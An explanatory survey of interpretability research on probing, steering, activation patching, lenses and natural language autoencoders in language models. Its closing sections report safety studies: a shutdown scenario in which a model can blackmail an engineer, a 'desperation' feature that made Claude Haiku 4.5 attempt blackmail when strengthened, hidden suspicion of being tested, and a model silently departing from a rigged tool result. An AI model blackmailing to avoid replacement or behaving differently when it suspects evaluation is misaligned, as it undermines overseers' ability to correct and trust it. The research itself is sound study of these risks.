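Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, an older language model, uses grammar to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property and subtracted the part of each hidden state h that lay along the probe's direction w:

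h' = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w

Removing the earlier direction w = (2, 0) changes the state (1.8, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). Every other state also gets 0 as its first number, so the probe can no longer tell the states apart. A new probe might still find the property along another direction. The researchers therefore kept training probes and removing their directions, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label.

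Before any information was removed, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly in the main test, where the word itself was visible. Removing information about coarse part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from its hidden states lowered this to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. A probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label, but removing this information left word prediction at 94%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the property mattered for word prediction.

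Even the phrase result depended on the task. When the word BERT had to predict was hidden, removing information about where phrases begin lowered its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Random removal lowered it by less than half a point, so BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries when it can't see the word.

Removing too many directions makes the random baseline useless. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests. For fine-grained part-of-speech tags, INLP removed 765 directions from hidden states that contain only 768 numbers. Accuracy fell to 15%, but removing 765 random directions lowered it to 5%, so the test gave no evidence that BERT used the tags.

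They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per tag. Each direction is the difference between the average state for that tag and the average for the others. Removing only 45 directions this way lowered accuracy to 65%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94%. BERT evidently did use the tags or something closely related to them.

To check whether removal had destroyed other information, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels as an extra input and retrained the later part of the network. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part-of-speech tags but reached only 74% for grammatical relations between words, so in that case removal had destroyed more than the intended property.

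Later layers can also restore information that has been removed. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), researchers erased all linear information about an object's spatial extent from a model's hidden states. One attention block later, a linear probe could read spatial extent nearly as well as before, because the network still had the information needed to rebuild it. A model that behaves normally after such an erasure may therefore still be using the property.

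### Why steering can fail

A model can cancel a change made at a single layer. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at one layer shifted the probe's reading there, but the shift disappeared a few layers later and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering at a range of layers did change the model's output.

The effect of adding a vector also depends on which tokens researchers add it to. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that a vector for autonomy made a model less likely to ask the user for input. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations when the researchers added the vector at all tokens and 0.64 when they added it only to the prompt. Adding it only to the generated tokens had no clear effect. Someone who had tested only the generated tokens might have concluded that the direction did nothing.

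The direction that best separates two groups may be a poor one for steering. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), steering Llama-3.1-8B with the average of several probes' directions gave a success score of 0.530. The direction with the strongest linear separation scored only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. The score had to exclude broken text. One setting had an apparent score of 0.276, although 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops.

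*The Geometry of Truth* explained that a trained classifier's weights can point well away from the difference between the groups' averages. Mehrafarin and Konstas measured this in their probes by comparing the weights with a direction almost identical to that difference. The median cosine between the two was only 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B, where 1 would mean the same direction.

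*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tried to correct for this by restricting probes to directions that strongly affect later parts of the network. The restricted probes steered better in all four models tested, with median improvements ranging from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma. Their median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes evidently relied partly on directions with little effect on the output.

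### Flipping an answer that was readable before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues used steering to test whether models settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. They studied five instruction-tuned models on four yes-or-no tasks: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible. Each task had 500 training and 500 test questions.

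The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a difference-of-means probe read the hidden state at the colon. It predicted the model's final answer with the following AUROCs, rounded to two decimals:

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
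| Social judgement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The prompts listed "yes" and "no" as options A and B in random order, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter. It also wasn't simply detecting the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right, so a probe that always predicted the correct answer would have mispredicted the model's answer about a third of the time.

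Logical deduction had the lowest AUROCs, and reasoning generally helped most on that task. It raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%, for example, so the model probably worked out many of those answers while writing its reasoning.

The researchers also replaced the reasoning with other text. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the replacement was reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task. So even when an answer was readable at the start, the text that followed could still change it.

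The steering test added the probe's direction w, scaled by α, to the hidden state at every token after the prompt. It used the layer where the probe had worked best.

They started with questions that the model had answered correctly and raised the strength in steps of 2, up to 20. A positive α pushed a "no" towards "yes", and a negative α did the reverse. The baseline was a new random vector for each question, of the same length and at right angles to w.

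The probe's direction flipped more answers than the random vectors did in every model and task. The random vectors' flip rate still generally levelled off at around 50%, as it would if the model were guessing. The difference was greatest in the two largest models, because random vectors disturbed them less. The baseline also included questions the model had got wrong, where its answers may be less stable, so the comparison may understate the difference.

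### What the model writes after steering

The text often changed to fit the new answer. In one example, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then labeled the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

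OpenAI's GPT-5-mini classified the wrong answers by whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed. In a sample of 200, it labelled 47 as confabulation (a false premise), 40 as non-entailment (a conclusion that didn't follow) and 108 as both. It labelled the other five as sound, which must be mistakes, since sound reasoning can't lead to a wrong answer. When it classified the same sample again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

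Any wrong answer with written reasoning must contain a false premise or a faulty inference, so finding these errors after steering is not in itself informative. The classification covered only answers flipped by the probe's direction. A better test would also classify ordinary mistakes, or answers flipped by random vectors, and compare how often these errors occur.

Cox and colleagues consider three other explanations for the flips:

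- Steering might simply have impaired the model's reasoning. The random baseline is good evidence against this as a full explanation, and the coherent false arguments are hard to attribute to general damage. But more than half of the sampled answers had both kinds of error, which became more common as steering got stronger.
- Steering might have changed the written reasoning, which then changed the answer. Non-entailment counts against this, because the reasoning there didn't support the new answer. Confabulation is compatible with it, and the substituted mistakes had already shown that text could change answers.
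- Steering might have pushed the model directly towards the word "yes" or "no" at the end. The researchers added the vector at every generated token, including those of the answer, so they can't exclude this. Non-entailment is what one would expect from such a push.

To separate these explanations, the researchers suggest stopping the steering just before the final answer. For now, the experiment supports the claim that a direction readable before the reasoning can affect the answer. It does not establish that the model had already decided by then and carried that decision through the reasoning, because the direction may instead represent a general concept, such as implausibility, from which the answer follows.

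The same method had little success on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms but was much lower on the other tasks, and steering changed few answers even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. Alternatively, the method may not suit this model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks.

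### Deciding whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026) did find large steering effects in reasoning models, though for a different kind of decision, whether to call a tool. They took requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, and gave them to Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B along with descriptions of tools, such as a weather lookup. They then recorded whether each model called one.

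Linear probes predicted this choice before the first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Their accuracy fell early in the reasoning and was almost perfect by the end. The initial prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time.

The prompt itself could explain much of the early result. In BFCL, requests that needed a tool and requests with no suitable tool came from different sets. A probe could do well by detecting which set a request came from or whether a tool matched it, even if the model hadn't yet decided to call the tool.

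The researchers computed a steering vector by subtracting the average hidden state before no-tool responses from the average before tool calls. They added or subtracted this vector during both the prompt and the response. Each test used 100 new examples, and the table gives the share of decisions that changed at the highest steering strength.

| Model and benchmark | Tool call changed to no tool | No tool changed to tool call |
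|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers added a true-or-false direction of similar size from an unrelated logic task, and it changed no decisions. This is a stricter baseline than a random vector, which will usually overlap very little with any direction the model uses. However, the paper describes adding the control vector "during generation" and doesn't mention the prompt. If the researchers left the prompt out, the comparison is uneven, and the autonomy experiment shows how much that can matter.

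Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with its reasoning mode on. The rates on When2Call were 49% and 62% with reasoning on, and 18% and 29% with it off. If the model had already made its decision and the reasoning had no influence on it, we would expect steering to work about as well with reasoning off. Steering therefore probably works partly by changing the reasoning, although the vector also acts on more tokens when the model writes more.

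In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool controlled the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music. The steered model argued that the user might want the volume tool and set the volume to 100.

Two language models compared the steered and unsteered responses. They agreed on the main change in 58 new tool calls by Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the response invented support for the call, and in the other five it dismissed a stated obstacle. Such justifications are expected when steering makes a model call a tool without a good reason. When steering stopped a tool call, the most common change was more hesitation.

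### Moving a state into another run

*Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes removal, which tests whether information matters to the behaviour, from patching, which tests whether that information is sufficient to produce it.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) patched hidden states from a chain of thought into a run where the model had to answer a GSM8K problem immediately. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 8.7% of the problems without reasoning, but at least one patch produced the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems.

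The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tried patching every token of the chain at about half the layers. Patching a 170-token chain at 16 layers gives 2,720 attempts. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, about 93% of problems would have at least one success. The success rate of individual patches is more informative. For Llama, it ranged from 18% to 33% depending on the layer, so patches succeeded much more often than direct answering did.

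The researchers also replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of the patches still worked. The content of the state therefore mattered in most cases. But that rate is still high for random vectors, perhaps because disturbing the model sometimes makes it reason instead of answering at once.

The successful patches may similarly have started the right kind of reasoning, since the model wrote out a solution after many of them. States copied from verbs worked 42% of the time in Llama, compared with 13% for numbers used in a calculation, and states from the first quarter of a chain worked better than later ones. We would expect the reverse if the patches mostly supplied a finished answer.

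In a November 2026 study, Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to 25 tasks and patched every token's state at three late layers. At the main layer, patching recovered the correct answer for an average of 17% of states in Llama-3.1-8B and 28% in Qwen2.5-7B. The models answered 46% and 52% of questions correctly without a patch, so a typical patch lowered accuracy.

Probes distinguished recovering states from failed ones with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80, but they might have relied on position, since early states recover more answers. To check, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes. These reached AUROCs of only 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains little of the original result.

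They then built a direction for each question from the average of its recovering states, c₊, and the average of its failed states, c₋:

d = c₊ − 0.5c₋

They turned the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt, z, to point along d while keeping its length:

z' = ‖z‖ × d / ‖d‖

After this single change, Llama answered 85% of questions correctly and Qwen 86%, compared with 69% and 77% for ordinary chains of thought. The responses averaged 19 tokens, about a tenth the length of those chains. Turning the state towards the failed average lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%.

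These figures don't mean that the models could have done without reasoning, because the researchers used the correct answers to build the directions. When the correct answer is "yes", the recovering states are those that make the model say "yes", so the direction may do little more than push the model towards that word. This would also explain why an average direction for a whole task didn't improve accuracy, since the answers differ between questions. Predicting the direction from the prompt alone didn't improve it either.

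The arithmetic results are harder to explain as a push towards a particular word, because the models wrote out short calculations. The directions also recovered the answer to 64% of the questions that Llama had got wrong both with and without reasoning, and 70% of those that Qwen had. The states behind those directions came from reasoning chains that had ended in a wrong answer, so a state can be enough to produce the right answer in another run even if the original run got it wrong.

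### Testing a whole hypothesis

Researchers can also test a complete account of how a model reaches its answer. They write the account as a small program and specify which part of the hidden states should hold each variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind this approach. Its main test, an interchange intervention, could work as follows for the hypothesis that a model adds three numbers by first computing S, the sum of the first two:

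1. Run the model on 4 + 5 + 6 and save the part of the hidden state that should hold S, which is 9.
2. Run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and replace the same part of the state with the saved one.
3. Make the same change in the program, which now computes 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Check whether the model also answers 12.

If the model still answers 6, the swap had no effect. If it answers 15, the swap carried over more than S. Swapping a random part of the same size shows whether the chosen location matters. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the model and the program agree. The program is an exact abstraction of the network at 100% accuracy and an approximate one below that (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024).

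A high score means little if the researcher can use any translation between states and variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any neural network to any algorithm. Researchers therefore usually allow only linear translations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no pretrained large language model was known to hold a causal variable in a nonlinear form. This gives the restriction some support, but researchers who look mainly for linear forms are unlikely to find others.

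The method suits short problems with known intermediate values, like the sums Kudo and colleagues used. It's much harder to write a testable program for a long chain of thought that changes approach several times.

### Do features become readable before they can steer?

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared when during training a property becomes readable along a direction in a model's hidden states and when steering along that direction starts to work. The study used six models from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. The models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and each was tested at eight points in training on four kinds of artificial task.

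Probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from the first snapshot, taken after 1,000 training steps. The models' output scores took much longer to distinguish right from wrong answers. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last snapshot.

Xun then added each probe's direction to the hidden states and compared its effect on the answer score with that of random directions of the same length:

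z = (effect − average random effect) / standard deviation of random effects

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot, z was between −2 and 2, so the effect was indistinguishable from a random one. Chance alone would put about two outside this range. Of the five that fell outside it, four were negative and came early in training. The only clearly positive effect was in the largest model after 8,000 steps, and it had disappeared by the next snapshot.

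The paper's results show readable directions with little influence on the answer. Steering never became reliably effective, so the results don't support the subtitle's claim that representations "become readable before they become causal". Xun reports that stronger steering didn't help, but the study changed only one layer at a time, and *Stories in Space* found that this can hide an effect.

A high probe score after 1,000 steps may also partly reflect a shortcut. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that probes on untrained Pythia models already reached 0.86 to 0.89 on number tasks, apparently by recognising individual numbers. Xun didn't check for this by testing models before training.

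*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared probes on the whole hidden state with probes restricted to directions that affect the output. The gap between them widened during training in all five usable Pythia models. This could mean that more of the readable information lies outside the directions that affect the output, but the paper cautions that the restriction itself may change how well the probes work.

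Finished models can show the same mismatch. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), probes on a Qwen model distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model itself missed 79 of 144 hazards. The best steering attempt corrected 19 of the 79 misses and turned four of the 65 correct detections into errors. A method based on sparse autoencoders changed nothing, even though it used 3,695 features associated with hazards.

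### Which features steer?

In *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic researchers Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) looked for ways to predict which directions will affect a model's behaviour. They studied features, which are directions learned by a network similar to a sparse autoencoder. Researchers usually interpret a feature from the text that activates it most strongly and the words it directly promotes. Two features can look alike by these measures and still have different effects.

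When researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, it activated two features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature connected most strongly to later features for colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. So the model did use this feature to give the colour code, but didn't need it to answer the first question.

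The researchers tested whether such connections help in general. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, and in each group only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to have an effect. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing averages 0.5. Claude scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when the connections to later features were added. The improvement is modest and comes from only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

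The same method helped narrow down a set of features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally refuses to take part. Only one candidate feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others led to features for discussing it. Of the candidates tested this way, only that feature made the model attempt blackmail when strengthened.

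## Can hidden states be translated into words?

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. If it doesn't occur to a researcher that a model might represent its user as a Russian speaker, they won't train a probe to check. Other methods turn a hidden state into words, so a researcher can read it without deciding in advance what to look for. But a fluent description is easy to believe even when it's wrong or only repeats what was in the prompt.

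### Early methods and Activation Oracles

The logit lens dates from 2020. It applies the model's final scoring matrix, W_U, to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between didn't exist:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that the list is informative in late layers but mostly noise in early ones, where the model stores information in a different form. The tuned lens tries to correct for this by training a map for each layer to match the model's eventual output. It predicts that output well, but for the same reason it tends to jump to the answer and miss the intermediate steps.

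Patchscopes (2024) can translate a hidden state into whole phrases. A researcher patches the hidden state into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and a model completes the prompt. The method needs no training if the same model produces the hidden state and completes the prompt.

An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in December 2025, though others had already begun to build such models. The training data pairs hidden states with questions that researchers can answer from the original conversation. In one example, a user has asked for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives hidden states from the conversation and must describe how the assistant engages the user. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles answered better after initial training on a more general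 task, reconstructing the text around a hidden state.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found two problems. Rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers. When the researchers asked one why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, its answer was an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. The oracles' narrow training data probably made both problems worse. But any question gives an oracle a hint about plausible answers, and researchers can train it only on cases where they already know the answer.

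### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, designed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to avoid both the questions and the known answers. An NLA consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the original model on ordinary text, save a hidden state h from a middle-to-late layer, and rescale it to length 1.
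2. Insert h into a prompt for the verbalizer, in the place where one token's vector would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description, z, of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which never receives h or the original text. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that h came from, plus a small learned map that turns its last hidden state into a rebuilt state, ĥ.
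4. Measure the error, ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, so that descriptions that lead to smaller errors become more likely.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it samples words, and the error can't pass back through a sampled word as it does through ordinary calculations. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

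FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean state)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 when the guess is always the mean state and 1 when reconstruction is perfect. If states lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from the mean and the average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not reward explanations for being true. The two models could develop a code that humans can't read but that lets the reconstructor recover h. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The verbalizer could also copy the original text, from which the reconstructor could recompute the state, or add false details that don't harm the reconstruction.

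To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer during reinforcement learning for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. They asked Claude to read a passage, without seeing the hidden states, and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end. The verbalizer therefore began by learning to imitate Claude's guesses about a model's thoughts, and its descriptions will sound like reports of thinking whether or not the hidden state supports them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

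### How accurate are the descriptions?

The researchers built five tests in which they could tell what a hidden state should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the context. Descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The results therefore don't show that the hidden states reveal anything the text doesn't.

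To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only a little, so most of the useful information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

False statements were common in the descriptions, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to identify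 individual errors. All of these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can look up. It is an assumption that the same rules of thumb hold for claims about a model's reasoning.

An NLA also offers a way to test a description by steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme that the model went on to use. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and computed

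Δ = reconstructor(edited description) − reconstructor(original description)

Adding a scaled version of Δ to the hidden state at that one token made the model end the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, sometimes in clumsy sentences. This could mean the description had captured a plan, but Δ might just make the word "mouse" more likely.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the system prompt, then steered the model with the difference between the vectors for the two versions. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit contained no number for the vector to promote, so it must have worked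 through something like the meaning of the rule. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The researchers used other methods to check two findings from safety audits. In one, a tool was rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. To check this, they used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each learned feature contributes to a particular output. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and contributed more to the answer than the feature for the tool's result.

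In the other, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept referring to the user as a Russian speaker, even before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This made them suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. Probably no one would have trained a probe for this beforehand.

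### The Jacobian lens

An NLA needs two extra language models and generates hundreds of tokens for every hidden state. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, needs one matrix per layer, so it uses little enough compute to monitor a model as it runs. Like the logit lens, it returns a ranked list of tokens, but it also estimates the effect of the layers that the logit lens skips.

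For each layer l, the researchers compute

J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final hidden state at position t′ when one number of the hidden state at layer l and position t changes slightly. The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. The lens then reads a hidden state as

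J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h))

Suppose hidden states have two numbers, and the final scoring matrix uses the first as the score for "nine" and the second as the score for "wall". If a middle layer's state h is (0.2, 3), the logit lens ranks "wall" first. But suppose the later layers typically move the second number to the first position and half of the first number to the second position. Then J_l · h = (3, 0.1), and the Jacobian lens ranks "nine" first.

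Each row of the matrix W_U · J_l is the J-lens vector for one token, the direction that makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to write that token now or later. The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt would mix this general tendency with effects specific to that prompt.

The lens can show the steps of a calculation that the model doesn't write out. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 without showing any working. In the lens, 21 reached the top of the list first, 42 about eight layers later (on a scale that divides the network's depth into 100), and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the intermediate values affected the answer at those depths. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens found the steps more reliably than the logit lens and the tuned lens. It did only modestly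 better than the logit lens on two of the sets, and Gurnee and colleagues still describe the logit lens as very useful.

To test whether the model uses what the lens reads, researchers exchanged the amounts of two J-lens vectors in the hidden states and left everything else unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. On 50 similar questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

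Swapping J-lens vectors should have some effect on the output, because they are defined as directions that affect it. The "ant" vector might also contain a little of the "6" vector, in which case swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth as swapping the numbers directly. But the animal swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number.

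Gurnee and colleagues also built difference-of-means probes for the unspoken step, without using the lens. They split each probe's direction into a part that a few J-lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part usually accounted for 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder had the expected effect in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers held the J-lens part fixed. This may help explain why directions that classify well are often poor for steering the model.

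### What is the J-space?

The J-space is the set of all sums of a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, each with a positive weight. Despite its name, it is not a linear subspace, the kind of region that probing researchers remove when they project out a direction. A linear subspace contains the sum of any two of its points, but the sum of two points in the J-space may need more vectors than the limit allows.

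Suppose a model had three J-lens vectors in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and only one could be used at a time. The J-space would then be three rays from the origin. It would contain (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum, (1, 1), which isn't on any of the rays. Without the limit, positive amounts of the three vectors could reach every point in the plane. Real models have more tokens in the vocabulary than numbers in a hidden state, so without a limit their J-lens vectors can typically produce any hidden state. The J-space includes only the hidden states that a few of the vectors can produce.

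In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at a time, beyond what random directions would produce. They accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states. Many of the 25 overlap in meaning, so they represent fewer separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the lens at any point, across all the middle layers combined.

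Gurnee and colleagues then switched off the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was already likely to write next. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and its scores barely changed on multiple-choice exam questions, judging sentiment or grammar, and finding an answer in a given passage. Its scores on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero under the strongest version of this removal. It became worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5 at summaries, analogies, translation, sonnets and simple ciphers.

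On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, removing the vectors hurt performance much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers suggest that the written steps hold information the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. If so, the lens should be most informative where the chain of thought is missing or leaves steps out.

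It is less clear which tasks depend on the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need it. Results on multiple-choice questions fit this description, but scores on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the fact itself, fell well below Haiku's. Results also varied between tasks on the same passage. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model worked on a Spanish text, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it continued the text in fluent Spanish. The model evidently represented the language in more than one form, and the lens read only one of them.

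Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a theory of conscious access in humans but take no position on subjective experience. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) discuss subjective experience from several perspectives in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black". The list also doesn't show how its words relate to one another, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts. In roughly the first third of the layers the readings are noise, and the researchers couldn't make sense of some later ones either. They tried to extend the lens to longer words by averaging the hidden states just before each word would appear, much as in a difference-of-means probe. This recovered "blackmail" whole, but like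 the tuned lens it sometimes skipped the intermediate steps and gave the answer.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Developers test how models behave when given an opportunity to do harm, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, and Anthropic used both methods to look for suspicions that models don't write down.

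In one run of a blackmail scenario like the one Goel and colleagues used, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer who planned to replace it, and it didn't mention a test. An NLA description of its hidden states included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if a grading model found a sign of test awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 counted as test-aware in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. The rate was below 1% for real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data. It exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven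 of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

The absolute figures mean little, because they depend on the rule of one in 50. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of a flag, a response would have a chance of

1 − 0.994^50 ≈ 0.26

of at least one. The comparison with real conversations is more informative, since the same rule applied there. But some of the flagged descriptions only noted that a problem had the format of SWE-bench or of another known test. A model can recognise the format of a question without believing that someone is testing it at that moment.

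Nobody can directly observe a model's belief that it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, and the measure fell or stayed the same in all of them. They also steered the model towards or away from test awareness on six evaluations, and the measure rose and fell as expected. The steering result is weaker than it seems, because the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbalizer may have just described the vector they added.

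The measure also missed known cases. In the blackmail scenario, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote about a test, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand. Even tokens right next to an explicit remark about testing had descriptions that didn't mention it.

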